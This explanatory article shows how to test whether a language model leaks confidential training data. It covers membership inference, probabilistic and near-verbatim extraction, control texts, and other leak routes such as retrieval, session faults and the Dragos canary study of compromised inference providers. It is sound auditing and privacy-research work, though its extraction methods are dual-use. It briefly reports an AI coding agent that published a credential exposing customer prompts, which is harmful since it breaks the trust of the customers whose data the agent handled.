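# Designing controlled experiments to test whether a language model leaks confidential training data

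## What it means for a model to leak confidential training data

A large language model learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text. It can then reproduce some of that text in its answers, word for word or nearly so. If the reproduced text was private to somebody, the model has leaked confidential training data. Leaks are hard to prove because a model can also produce text that resembles a private document it was never trained on. Researchers therefore run controlled experiments, which compare the model's behaviour on the suspect text with its behaviour where no leak is possible.

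Suppose a freight company circulates an internal memo with the sentence "We will close the Rotterdam depot on 14 March and move its 62 staff to Antwerp." Some months later, an employee asks a public chatbot about the company's plans, and the answer includes "the company will close its Rotterdam depot on 14 March and move the staff to Antwerp." The company wants to know whether the chatbot's model was trained on the memo. A model that never saw the memo could produce a similar sentence if it was trained on enough trade news, because freight companies do close depots and Antwerp is the next big port down the coast. The matching date is harder to explain this way.

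### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user supplies some text, called a prompt, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards.

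The rule for picking a token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, apart from small disturbances due to hardware. Random decoding, or sampling, draws the token in proportion to the probabilities, and the same prompt can then give a different answer on each run. Either way, the model assigns a probability to any whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

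P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a passage of the memo is 50 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time because it always picks the most likely token. Random decoding reproduces it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, which is about 0.005, or once in 200 attempts. A tester who samples ten answers and finds nothing therefore has little evidence that the model can't reproduce the passage. Such products quickly become tiny, so testers usually add logarithms instead (here 50 × ln 0.9 ≈ −5.3). Only some services report these log-probabilities to users.

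### Four claims about the memo

The company's question runs together four separate claims:

1. The memo was in the training data. In the usual term, it is a *member*.
2. The model memorised the memo: it gives the text a higher probability than predictability alone explains.
3. A user can extract the memo, by finding a prompt that makes the model output it.
4. The memo was confidential.

Extraction implies memorisation, and memorisation implies membership, since a model cannot memorise what was never in its training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Calling an output "extracted" assumes that it came from memory. If a chatbot prints the memo's sentence, that alone shows only that the chatbot generated it. The chatbot would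 also have printed it if the employee had pasted the sentence into the chat and asked for it back, whatever the training data.

None of these implications holds in reverse. A text can be in the training data (a "member") without being memorised enough for a test to detect. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Hubble* by training pairs of models that differed only in some added texts. They chose at random which texts to add and how often, from once to 256 times. They then ran four standard methods of membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. They measured the chance that each method scored a random member higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. For short biographies in their largest model, the methods reached only 0.52 to 0.57 when the text had appeared once, and 0.98 or more when it had appeared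 256 times. In a smaller model, texts added only during the first quarter of training had left no measurable trace by the end. Any test is therefore unlikely to detect a memo that appeared only once in a web crawl. These models were small by commercial standards, though, and scale has opposing effects, since larger models memorise after fewer repetitions while larger training sets dilute each text.

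A model may also memorise text that no user could realistically extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, examined *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published. To see how probable such prose is without memorisation, they measured the probabilities the model gave to passages from a novel by the same author that came out after the model's training data ended. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had higher probabilities than anything in the newer book's own prose, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A passage with probability 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. In a deployed chatbot, filters around the model can also block memorised text.

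Unlike the other three claims, confidentiality depends on facts outside the model. If the company announced the closure in a press release, the chatbot's sentence would reveal no secret, even if the memo was in the training data, memorised and easy to extract. The memo could also be secret and never have left the company's servers, in which case the sentence came from somewhere else. Querying the chatbot can't establish whether the information was secret. The company has to search its own records and the public web, and it should do so first, since the search takes little effort and may resolve the question. Even if the company establishes that the memo was in the training data, that doesn't show how it got there, since an employee may have posted it on a forum, for example.

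### The question as a hypothesis test

The standard way to weigh such evidence is a hypothesis test. The tester starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the model was trained without the memo, and asks how surprising the model's behaviour would be if that were true. To do this, the tester has to measure the behaviour as a number, the *score*. A natural choice is the probability that the model gives to the memo's sentence.

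If the company had 99 models built exactly like the chatbot's but trained without the memo, differing from one another only in the random choices made during training, it could score the memo's sentence under each of them and under the chatbot's model, giving 100 scores. If the null hypothesis is true, the chatbot's model is one more of the same kind, so its score is equally likely to take any rank from first to hundredth. If two of the other 99 models score at least as high as the chatbot's, the *p-value* is (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. This means that if the memo was not in the training data, the chatbot's score had a 3% chance of ranking at least this high.

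Before looking at the scores, the company must decide how much surprise it will demand. Say it will claim a leak only if the p-value is 0.05 or less, which means that the chatbot's score must exceed the fifth-highest of the other 99. That fifth-highest score is the *threshold*. The rule has two error properties, here in the form that Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give them:

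false-positive rate = Pr(score > threshold | trained without the memo)

power = Pr(score > threshold | trained with the memo)

The false-positive rate in the example is 5%. To measure the power, we would need another batch of models, trained with the memo. If 30 of 100 such models exceeded the threshold, the power would be 30%, meaning the test would miss 70% of leaks.

A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 97% chance that the model was trained on the document being tested. Suppose a law firm tests 1,000 client memos, 10 of which were in the training data, at a 5% significance level with 30% power. It can expect to flag 3 of the 10 memos that were in the training data and about 50 of the 990 that were not, so nearly all the flagged memos would be false positives. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false positives, and usually the number of true positives too.

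When a test has low power, failure to extract a text is also only weak evidence that the text was absent from the training data. Cooper and colleagues hold that it is no evidence at all, which is a little too strong, since non-members fail the test somewhat more often than members. But the *Hubble* figures suggest that the difference is slight for a text that appeared once, so a developer's report of finding no leak is almost uninformative unless it states the test's power.

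### The model nobody has

The 99 models do not exist, and even one would be hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues point out that the null hypothesis is vague until someone specifies which model without the memo it refers to. A rival company's model is unsuitable because it might give the sentence a low probability just from being worse at Dutch geography. They instead imagine that the developer collects a training set that includes the memo and then flips a coin. The developer keeps the memo on heads and removes it on tails, and everything else about the training is the same. The null hypothesis describes the model trained after tails.

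In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, this comparison changed the conclusion. Researchers gave Pythia 6.9B, a model with public training data, the start of a list of medical abbreviations. The model continued it word for word, with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and the next entries. The continuation occurred exactly once in the training data, so it looked like memorisation from a single exposure. But a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) from before that text had come up produced the same words, because the list was predictable to a model that had already trained on other medical text.

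Researchers can run the full experiment on small models by removing the text, retraining from scratch and repeating the test. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using models of up to 2.8 billion weights. They collected 50-token sequences that the model completed exactly when given the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they also deleted passages that partly overlapped the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the sequences it still completed had near-copies left in the data or followed a pattern such as counting.

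Researchers disagree about what the 40% proves. Liu and colleagues conclude that definitions of membership based on overlapping strings of words are unreliable. Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a training text is a member for all practical purposes, so its completion is not a counterexample to memorisation. The second reading is the useful one for the freight company. The comparison model's training data has to exclude the memo's forwarded versions, the draft with a different date and the email that quotes two paragraphs of it, because a model trained on any of these has in effect seen the memo.

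Retraining a commercial model is rarely affordable. Outsiders don't know the training set or the exact procedure, and the developer would have to pay for another training run. The whole *Hubble* suite took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, and its largest training set was only 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. A p-value based on ranks alone would also require many retrained models. With one, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5, for ranking first out of two, and reaching 0.01 takes 99 retrained models.

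Practical tests therefore get the repetition in other ways. Wei and colleagues randomised many texts within a single training run, and a developer can do something similar by planting canaries, which are random strings, in the data before training. A developer who keeps checkpoints can also continue training from one of them twice, once with the text and once without, as the Stanford group did. The freight company can do none of this, but it can compare the memo with controls, which are similar texts known to be absent from the training data. This tests many texts on one model instead of one text on many models. Zhang and colleagues think this substitution is unsound for ordinary documents, but Cooper and colleagues defend it for well-matched ones.

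### Who needs such tests

Data owners like the freight company are the obvious users of these tests, but they usually have the least access to the model. Developers have the most access and can test before release, while they can still remove a text and retrain.

Courts increasingly need the answer too, so far mostly in copyright cases. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Two European rulings have diverged on whether a model can contain a copy of a work. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT's model contained song lyrics, while the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Confidentiality is a different legal claim, but it raises much the same factual question about the model. Cooper reports that prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite weak evidence,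 a study whose headline figure counted matches of only five words and which did not test texts from outside the training data.

For regulators the issue is personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, issued an opinion saying that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity has to show that both the likelihood of extracting a person's training data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even unintentionally, are "insignificant", given all the means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB does not define "insignificant" numerically. It lists attacks that tests could cover, including membership inference and regurgitation of training data, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only. The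 developer's records should ideally show who tested the model, when, how, to what extent and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from this evidence that the safeguards were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability under EU data-protection law. The opinion would help the freight company only if its memo named people. A depot, a date and a headcount are trade secrets at most, and the company would have to produce its own evidence.

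## Other ways confidential text can appear in an output

A chatbot consists of a model and other software that chooses what the model reads before it answers, stores the user's past conversations and passes requests between servers, which may belong to several companies. When the freight company's depot closure appears in an answer, any of these parts could have supplied the sentence, or the model could have made it up. A tester has to rule out these explanations before attributing the sentence to the training data, and it makes sense to start with the ones that are common and easy to check.

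If the developer has published the model's weights, the tester can exclude most of these explanations by running the model on a computer with no network connection. Confidential text then can't reach the output through a search engine, another user or a stolen password. With a commercial chatbot, the tester has to check each explanation separately.

### Text that the model read before answering

A model generates its answer from its context, which is all the text it receives for that answer. The context includes the user's message, earlier messages in the chat and often instructions or documents that the user never sees. The model can copy any of this text with a probability close to 1.

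The employee may have supplied the text without noticing. "Is it true that we're moving 62 people from Rotterdam to Antwerp on 14 March?" already contains the main details of the memo, so an answer that repeats them is not evidence of a leak. The tester should save everything sent to the chatbot and ignore any detail in the answer that also appears there. This applies to extraction tests too, where testers often supply the first half of a document and ask for the rest. The tester can also check for copying by changing a detail, such as writing 21 March in the prompt. If the answer also has 21 March, the model is copying the prompt. If it has 14 March, the date came from somewhere other than the prompt.

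Confidential text in an output may have come from a document the service fetched. Many chatbots search the web, company versions often search the company's own files, and some keep notes from a user's earlier chats in a "memory". This text all enters the model's context as if the user had pasted it. A link to a source in the answer is the obvious sign. Dates can be more conclusive, because a model that finished training in January can't have learned a memo written in February.

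To rule out retrieval, the tester repeats the question from a new account with web search, file access and memory switched off. An outsider can't confirm that the switches work, but the company can check for retrieval by editing its own files. For example, it could change the headcount in the stored memo from 62 to 67 and ask again. An answer of 67 came from the file store, while an answer of 62 came from an older copy or another source.

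### Another user's session or a compromised account

Services handle many conversations on the same machines, and a programming fault can deliver one user's text to another. Such text usually has nothing to do with the question, may arrive with an error message and often can't be reproduced. Memorised text stays in the weights, so the model should produce it again. If the model gives the memo's sentence a probability of 1 in 200 for a certain prompt, the tester should see it about five times in 1,000 fresh attempts, with a 0.7% chance of never seeing it. A sentence that appears once and then not again in 1,000 attempts is therefore unlikely to be memorised that strongly, although a weakly memorised one could have appeared once by luck.

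Getting the same output repeatedly doesn't prove memorisation either, because some services store answers and reuse them for similar questions. The tester can reduce this risk by rewording the prompt and using different accounts on different days.

If an intruder has been using the account, the unfamiliar text usually appears in the chat history, alongside questions the owner never asked. The owner should check the login records for unknown devices, change the password, end all other sessions and repeat the test from a new account. An intruder can also read whatever the employee pasted into earlier chats. A rival that knows about the Rotterdam closure may have learned of it this way, without any model reproducing the memo.

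### Published copies and invented text

Besides checking whether the closure was secret, the company needs to search for online copies of the memo and find out when each was posted. A copy posted before the model's training ended could explain the output even if no one trained the model on the company's private files.

Owners often don't know that such copies exist. According to ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found*, researchers at Truffle Security found 11,908 working keys and passwords, about one for every 224,000 pages, in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Website programmers had left them in the code behind the pages. An ordinary web search may miss text there, so the tester should search web archives as well.

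Finally, the model may have invented the text. If an invented closing date is equally likely to fall on any of 250 working days, a single answer has a 0.4% chance of matching the memo. An employee who asks 50 times has an 18% chance of at least one match. The tester therefore has to count every attempt, including those without a match. The tester should also ask about depots that the company is not closing. If the chatbot also gives a date and a headcount for a closure in Hamburg, it probably invented the Rotterdam answer. Predictable text and invented names that recur across sessions need more elaborate controls.

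### The Gemini notebook

hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) describes a case that nobody has settled. Researchers at hCaptcha, a security company, deliberately triggered an error in the Gemini API, through which programs use Google's models. They received what looked like another user's notebook, a document that mixes computer code with its results. It analysed 50,000 film reviews and included a folder name with somebody's apparent username.

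The researchers had sent nothing related to programming, so they would have expected invented text to look different. They also searched the web for the notebook's distinctive parts and found no identical text, which is some evidence against memorisation. Google could not reproduce the fault and eventually concluded that the model might have invented (hallucinated) the notebook.

The notebook's contents mostly support Google. The code imports a tool from a module that doesn't exist. It splits each review into a list of words and then applies a function that works only on unsplit text, yet the notebook shows results as if this had worked. The notebook also gives the size of a table that would need about 47 gigabytes of memory, and only later shows a memory error. hCaptcha lists these problems but points out that a real user could have edited the notebook after running it or pasted several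 versions together.

Invention seems the more likely explanation. Analysing this set of reviews is a common programming exercise, and a model that receives a broken or empty prompt can produce common kinds of text. The absence of programming in the researchers' inputs is therefore weak evidence of a session fault. But the mistakes don't rule out a session fault, since the other user could have been working with faulty code that a model had written.

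A control with two accounts could have proved a session fault. One account would trigger the error while the other sent prompts that each contained a new random string. If one of those strings appeared in the first account's output, the model could not have invented it or learned it in training. Finding none of the strings would be much weaker evidence against a fault. If the second account sent 1 in 10,000 of the requests that the fault could expose, even 100 leaked prompts would have only about a 1% chance of including one from that account.

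Google was better placed to settle the matter because it could search its records for the notebook. It would have needed the stored prompts themselves. hCaptcha suggests that stored hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text, might be enough, but the notebook arrived cut off, and the hash of a complete prompt doesn't match the hash of a fragment.

### Moore's single-use secrets

Random strings can also show where a prompt goes after it leaves the user's computer. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, ran a large experiment on this from July to November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that his team put trackable secrets into about two million prompts and sent them to AI services. Dragos calls these secrets canaries, but unlike the canaries that developers plant in training data, they test what happens to a prompt.

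Many AI services don't run models themselves but send requests to inference providers, which are companies that run models on their own servers. Sometimes a router chooses the provider. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Moore put each fake secret in only one prompt, sent to one provider. The secrets included web links, passwords and keys to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Moore controlled the systems that would record any attempt to use them.

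Each key appeared in only one prompt, so a login with that key identified the prompt, and Dragos could look up its provider, model, router and privacy setting. An AWS secret key has 40 characters, each with 64 possible values, so a random guess has a chance of about 10⁻⁶⁶ of matching any of two million keys. The experiment therefore has a false-positive rate of practically zero for the claim that somebody had read the prompt.

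One prompt can still pass through several companies, so Dragos also mapped the routes, using two methods described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Dragos included in each request a link to an image on its server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router that handled one added its own wrapping to the error message from the next system, which revealed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

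The most serious finding in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) was that attackers had broken into three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers stole every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers were also handling those. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, under which the provider is not supposed to store the prompt.

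Other leaks happened without a break-in. On an online marketplace for model access, sellers offered the lowest price, recorded the prompts they received and tried to use the secrets in them. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Dragos also found a router that was sending some requests to this marketplace without disclosing it.

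A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

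A triggered secret doesn't show why it was read. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a notice that the Chinese developer MiniMax published on 24 November. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. It reported no sign that prompts had reached third parties. Automatic scanning is a plausible reason for opening links in bulk, but it breaks a promise of zero retention if the system also stores the links, as MiniMax's did.

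These leaks came from the service chain rather than the model weights. Because the weights are fixed after training, a model can't learn a key from one user's prompt and reveal it to the next. A provider could train a later model on stored prompts, but some attackers needed only hours, which is too little time for that. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. That would also explain why every request from certain periods was stolen, whereas the *Hubble* results suggest that a model would retain little from texts it had seen once.

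If a provider stored the prompts and trained a model on them, but nobody tried the secrets, Moore would have received no signal from the experiment. Detecting the training would require querying later models for the same strings.

The router company OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which gives access to a particular model at a particular provider. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter's own systems. Neither company has named the three providers it refers to, so they may not be the same three.

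*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes a leak disclosed by Together AI, another inference provider. The company had stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July for testing. An AI coding agent published a credential that gave access to the samples, and an outsider downloaded them, including five decoy credentials that researchers had planted. A customer whose password leaked this way could easily have blamed the model. As a control, the customer could have had the model score the password alongside random passwords that nobody had sent. The real password should have scored no higher than the random ones if the model had not memorised it.

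Users may not know which providers handled their text. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November 2026, a breach at the provider Fireworks AI exposed some chats from the AI feature of Notion, a note-taking service. Anyone investigating a leak therefore needs a list of every company that received the text.

| Explanation | Distinguishing sign | Step that excludes it |
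|---|---|---|
| The prompt supplied the text | The answer follows when the tester changes a detail in the prompt | Save the full prompt, ignore details it contains and repeat without them |
| Search, retrieval or memory supplied it | The answer links to a source, or the text is newer than the model's training | Use a new account with these features off, or run published weights offline |
| A fault showed another user's session | Unrelated text arrives with an error and doesn't come back | Ask the operator to search stored prompts; random strings from a second account can confirm a fault but not exclude one |
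| Somebody compromised the account | The history contains chats that the owner never wrote | Check logins, end other sessions and repeat from a new account |
| Somebody had published the text | A copy was online before training ended | Search the web and web archives for distinctive phrases |
| The model invented it | Details vary between runs or don't match the original | Count all attempts and ask the same question about invented cases |
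| Somebody in the service chain read the prompt | The secret turns up in a login attempt or a page request, without any model output | Trace the providers; for future prompts, put a different trackable secret in each |

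## Deciding what counts as a match

A tester should write down which outputs count as reproducing the document before querying the model, because almost any output can look close enough afterwards. If the chatbot gives the memo's date but the wrong headcount, the freight company will be tempted to call it a match. The tester also has to apply the same rule to the controls, since a lenient rule produces more matches even for texts the model never saw.

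### Where to cut the text

In the usual test, the tester splits a document into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it produces the suffix. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used 50 tokens for each part, while Liu and colleagues mostly used 25. Cooper and colleagues describe 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the standard minimum for the suffix. They found that with 10-token suffixes, texts from outside the training data passed the test about a quarter as often as training texts.

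A longer prefix gives the model more context, so it tends to draw out more memorised text, but it also makes the rest easier to guess. The prefix should therefore end before the confidential details. If it ends with "We will close the Rotterdam depot on", the model has to supply the date and the headcount. If it ends with "move its 62 staff to", the only detail left in the sentence is "Antwerp", which is easy to guess.

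The prefix doesn't always have to be exact. The Stanford AI Lab group gives the example of the first Harry Potter novel, whose opening many models have memorised. A prompt that changes the Dursleys' name to Weasley still produces "perfectly normal, thank you very much". So a company that has only a draft of the leaked document can still run a test.

Some researchers search for a prompt instead of using the document's own words. In one published method, a program looks for a short string of tokens that makes the model output a target, and the target counts as memorised if the string is shorter than the target. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. The search succeeded with a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with one that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The 22-token prompt for Brunson's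 23-token remark included "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", which all appear in the remark. A tester who searches for prompts has to run the same search for the controls.

### How to measure closeness

An exact-match rule is simple, but it misses a leak if a single comma differs. A near-verbatim rule allows a stated number of differences, so it needs a way to count them. The *Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which two texts have different tokens. The *Levenshtein distance*, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *ROUGE-L* measures similarity using the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For texts of equal length, the score is the number of words in this series divided by the number of words in each text, so identical texts score 1.

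The table compares two outputs with the memo's sentence, "We will close the Rotterdam depot on 14 March and move its 62 staff to Antwerp", counting in words for simplicity.

| Output | Hamming | Levenshtein | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the company will close its Rotterdam depot on 14 March and move the staff to Antwerp" | 13 | 5 | 0.75 |
| "We will close the Rotterdam depot on 21 April and move its 40 staff to Antwerp" | 3 | 3 | 0.81 |

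The chatbot's actual answer has a Hamming distance of 13 because one extra word at the start shifts most of the sentence out of alignment. Edit distance accounts for the shift. But the other output scores closer to the memo on all three measures, even though its date and headcount are wrong, because the measures give every word the same weight. If the date is what makes the memo confidential, the tester should require the exact date and allow differences only in the words around it.

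The tolerance also has to suit the text. Five edits in a 50-token suffix leave most of it intact. But for a nine-digit account number, allowing five wrong digits would accept about one random guess in 120, compared with one in a billion if the match must be exact. Allowing two wrong digits would still make a chance match about 3,000 times as likely as requiring an exact match.

### One answer or a probability

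Researchers most often test for extraction by generating a single greedy answer and checking whether it reproduces the suffix. This takes one query, but it can miss text that ordinary users would see.

Hayes and colleagues found a suffix that Pythia 12B failed to reproduce in full with greedy decoding. The answer matched the first 36 tokens, then diverged because the correct next token was only the second most probable. If the model had chosen that token, greedy decoding would have produced the rest of the suffix correctly. With random decoding, the model had a 16.2% probability of producing the whole suffix.

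*Probabilistic extraction* uses this probability as the score, calculated as the product of token probabilities from the introduction, applied to the suffix. A tester with access to the token probabilities can compute it without sampling, by running the whole document through the model once and reading off the probability of each correct token. The result depends on the decoding rule, so the tester has to fix that too. Hayes and colleagues used top-40 decoding, which draws only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a suffix has probability zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40.

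If the suffix has probability P, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For the example above, 17 attempts give a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues therefore report extraction for a given number of attempts and chance of success, instead of a plain yes or no.

The choice between greedy decoding and probabilistic extraction makes a large difference to the measured leak rate. On 10,000 examples from the energy company Enron's emails in the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while probabilistic extraction reached 9.04% with enough attempts. The choice can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under probabilistic extraction with any number of attempts. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk when users make only a few attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, the share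 of emails with at least an even chance of appearing matched the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts.

Given enough attempts, a model might eventually produce any text, even text it wasn't trained on. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 emails from outside the training data. They found that 4.4% of the Enron examples and 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of being produced within 500,000 attempts. The gap is reassuring, but the unseen emails came from a collection for testing spam filters, and spam may be harder or easier to predict than office correspondence.

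### Adding up the near-copies

The probability above covers only the exact suffix. Under a near-verbatim rule, the tester needs the total probability of all continuations within the tolerance, and there are far too many to check individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allowing up to two changed tokens in a 50-token suffix gives more than 10¹² variants. The tester could sample continuations and count how many fall within the tolerance, but if the total probability is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples.

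*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation. Beam search builds several continuations in parallel. At each step, the paper's version extends each of 20 partial continuations by its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the last token, it keeps all 800. The tester discards those outside the tolerance and adds up the probabilities of the rest. This sum is a lower bound on the true total, because the search can miss variants within the tolerance but never counts any outside it. The procedure takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

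Keeping 20 partial continuations is enough because any continuation with a probability of 0.001 or more mostly follows the model's top choices. A token that isn't the top choice has a probability of at most 1/2, and 0.5¹⁰ is less than 0.001, so such a continuation can depart from the top choice at most nine times in 50 tokens. It therefore stays near the top of the ranking throughout, and beam search keeps the highest-ranked partial continuations. A refined version also drops any partial continuation that can no longer end up within the tolerance, which leaves more room for the others.

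For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact suffix a probability of 14%, while the near-verbatim total was at least 72%. The researchers also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001, and allowed up to five edits in the near-verbatim tests:

| | Exact | Near-verbatim |
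|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Match rates stayed close to zero for 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the training data ended, so the looser rule did not simply match more text of every kind.

Many of the additional matches found by near-verbatim matching differ only trivially from the original. For Llama 2 70B and *Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed only under the near-verbatim rule, and 1,289 of these had an exact probability of zero. In one case the only difference was a space after a dash. An exact-match test would have found no risk for such passages, so near-verbatim matching is the better default for prose. It still can't show that a text is safe, because a lower bound of zero may only mean that the search missed the relevant variants.

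### Predictability matters more than length

Testers often set a minimum length for a match, such as 50 tokens. Length is easy to count but only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. The evidence is stronger when a model would be less likely to produce the text without having been trained on it.

A short match can be much stronger evidence of a leak than a long one. Suppose the chatbot outputs a 40-token notice from the bottom of the company's emails, saying that the message is confidential and that anyone who received it by mistake should delete it. Millions of emails end this way, so a model that never saw the company's emails could still produce the notice. If it gives each token a probability of 0.95, it will produce the whole notice with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If the chatbot instead outputs the company's nine-digit account number, and the bank chose the digits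 at random, a model that never saw the number would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it in a single guess.

The surprise in bits is −log₂ P, so each extra bit means the text is half as likely. The notice carries about 3 bits and the account number about 30. Real account numbers may carry fewer. If the first three digits identify the branch and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, only five digits are free and the surprise falls to about 17 bits. The tester also has to name the account in advance, because if the bank has a million customers, a random nine-digit number has a 0.1% chance of belonging to one of them.

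Boilerplate complicates matching because models complete so much of it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a version of OLMo 2 1B the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 25 exactly. Many of the documents it completed were software licences or other stock text, such as "You've got family at Ancestry." A tester who counts such completions as leaks of private documents will overestimate how much the model leaks.

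Specialised text can be predictable too. The medical list that Pythia 6.9B continued word for word is an example of what the Stanford group calls the illusion of verbatim memorisation. The prompt ended with the abbreviation "SGOT:", and the output began with the words it stands for. A model that has learned such abbreviations can predict most of the list without copying it.

Matching words are not independent pieces of evidence, even in a text that the model has memorised. The Stanford group replaced parts of the model's internal state with parts from unrelated prompts to see which words of the Harry Potter opening depended on the prompt. In "thank you very much", the word "thank" depended on the mention of the Dursleys, but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". Once the model had recalled the start of the phrase, it could complete the rest from its general knowledge of English, so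 counting all four words as separate matches overstates the evidence.

A tester can calculate the chance of guessing a random number from how the number was chosen. For prose, the tester has to estimate how predictable the text is from other texts or other models. The tested model's own probabilities are unsuitable for this because memorisation raises them.

### An audit of partial-prompt tests

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often predictable endings cause errors in a widely used test for benchmark contamination. This contamination occurs when a model has trained on the questions used to evaluate it. The tester gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it completes the rest. A test for a leaked memo uses the same procedure, so predictable endings could cause errors there too.

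Anand tested seven open-weight models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The controls were 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AIME, an American maths contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, but three of the models might have seen the 2025 ones. The models received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem's words and continued the text with greedy decoding. Anand scored the continuations by exact match and by ROUGE-L, and flagged a problem as memorised if ROUGE-L was at least 0.75.

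ROUGE-L flagged far more problems when few words were left to complete. With a 60% prefix, it flagged 31.5% of MATH-500 problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when at most 8 words remained, compared with 5.5% when at least 25 remained. The 5.5% is only 3 of 55 problems, but the other models showed the same pattern, and five of them had no flags among the longest remainders. Between 49% and 73% of each model's flags came from remainders of at most 8 words.

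The controls show that many such flags are false. Exact matching produced no false positives on the AIME problems with prefixes of 40% or 60%. With an 80% prefix, it flagged 8.6% of them across the seven models, and 6.2% of the 2026 problems alone. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which can be all that remains after an 80% prefix. ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% of the controls with a 60% prefix and 13.1% with an 80% prefix.

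Anand had expected endings shared by many problems to explain at least 30% of the MATH-500 flags at 60%, but they explained only 21%. Most of the short endings were predictable from the particular problem, for example because the last words repeated a quantity already defined in the prefix. Removing common phrases from a test is therefore not enough to eliminate predictable endings.

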